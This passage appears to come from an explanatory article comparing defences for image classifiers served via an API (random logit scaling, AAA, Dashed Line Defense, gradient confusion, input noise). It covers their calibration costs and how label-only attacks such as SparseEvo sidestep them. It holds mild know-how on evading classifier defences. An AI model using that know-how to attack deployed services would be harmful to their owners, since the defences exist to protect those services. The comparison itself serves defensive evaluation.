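One common measure of the damage is expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, *Random Logit Scaling* reports these values:

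| Defence | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.027 |
| AAA, sine | 0.022 |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 0.030 |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 0.045 |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0.040 |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0.045 |

The last figure matches the network's error rate of 4.47%, which is the calibration error of a classifier that assigned 100% confidence to every answer. With the wider range, 99% of the draws exceed 10, which pushes almost every top probability close to 1 and leaves the customer with little more than a label. The increase from scaling looks small because this network is rarely wrong. On a network with 76% accuracy, the same scaling would produce a calibration error of about 0.24.

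Dashed Line Defense can mislead a customer by understating the classifier's confidence. In a two-class case, a true lead of 4 logits means 98% confidence, but if the service reports a lead of 0.6, the customer sees 65%. The defense limits the change in the lead to τ, but the paper doesn't measure calibration.

Gradient confusion changed ImageNet probabilities by an average total of 0.58, which means it moved 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. Random logit scaling changed them by 0.33, AAA by 0.28 and input noise by 0.11. An owner whose customers can tolerate changes this large could consider returning only the label, which would give the attacker no scores.

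### Attackers who ignore the scores

AAA, Dashed Line Defense, random logit scaling and gradient confusion all aim to leave every label unchanged, so a label-only attack works just as well with them as without them. With about 100 changed pixels, the label-only attack SparseEvo had an 83% success rate on an ordinary ResNet-50. The score-based BruSLeAttack reached only 46.8% against random logit scaling, even with twice as many queries. The images differed, but an attacker facing random logit scaling would probably do better to ignore the scores, so the 46.8% greatly understates the danger.

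Spoiling the scores could be more useful against targeted attacks, where losing them sets an attacker back far more. The tests of these defences against sparse attacks appear to have been untargeted, so they don't measure this benefit. Input noise can also disturb a label-only attack because it sometimes changes the label, but it sometimes changes the label for honest customers too.
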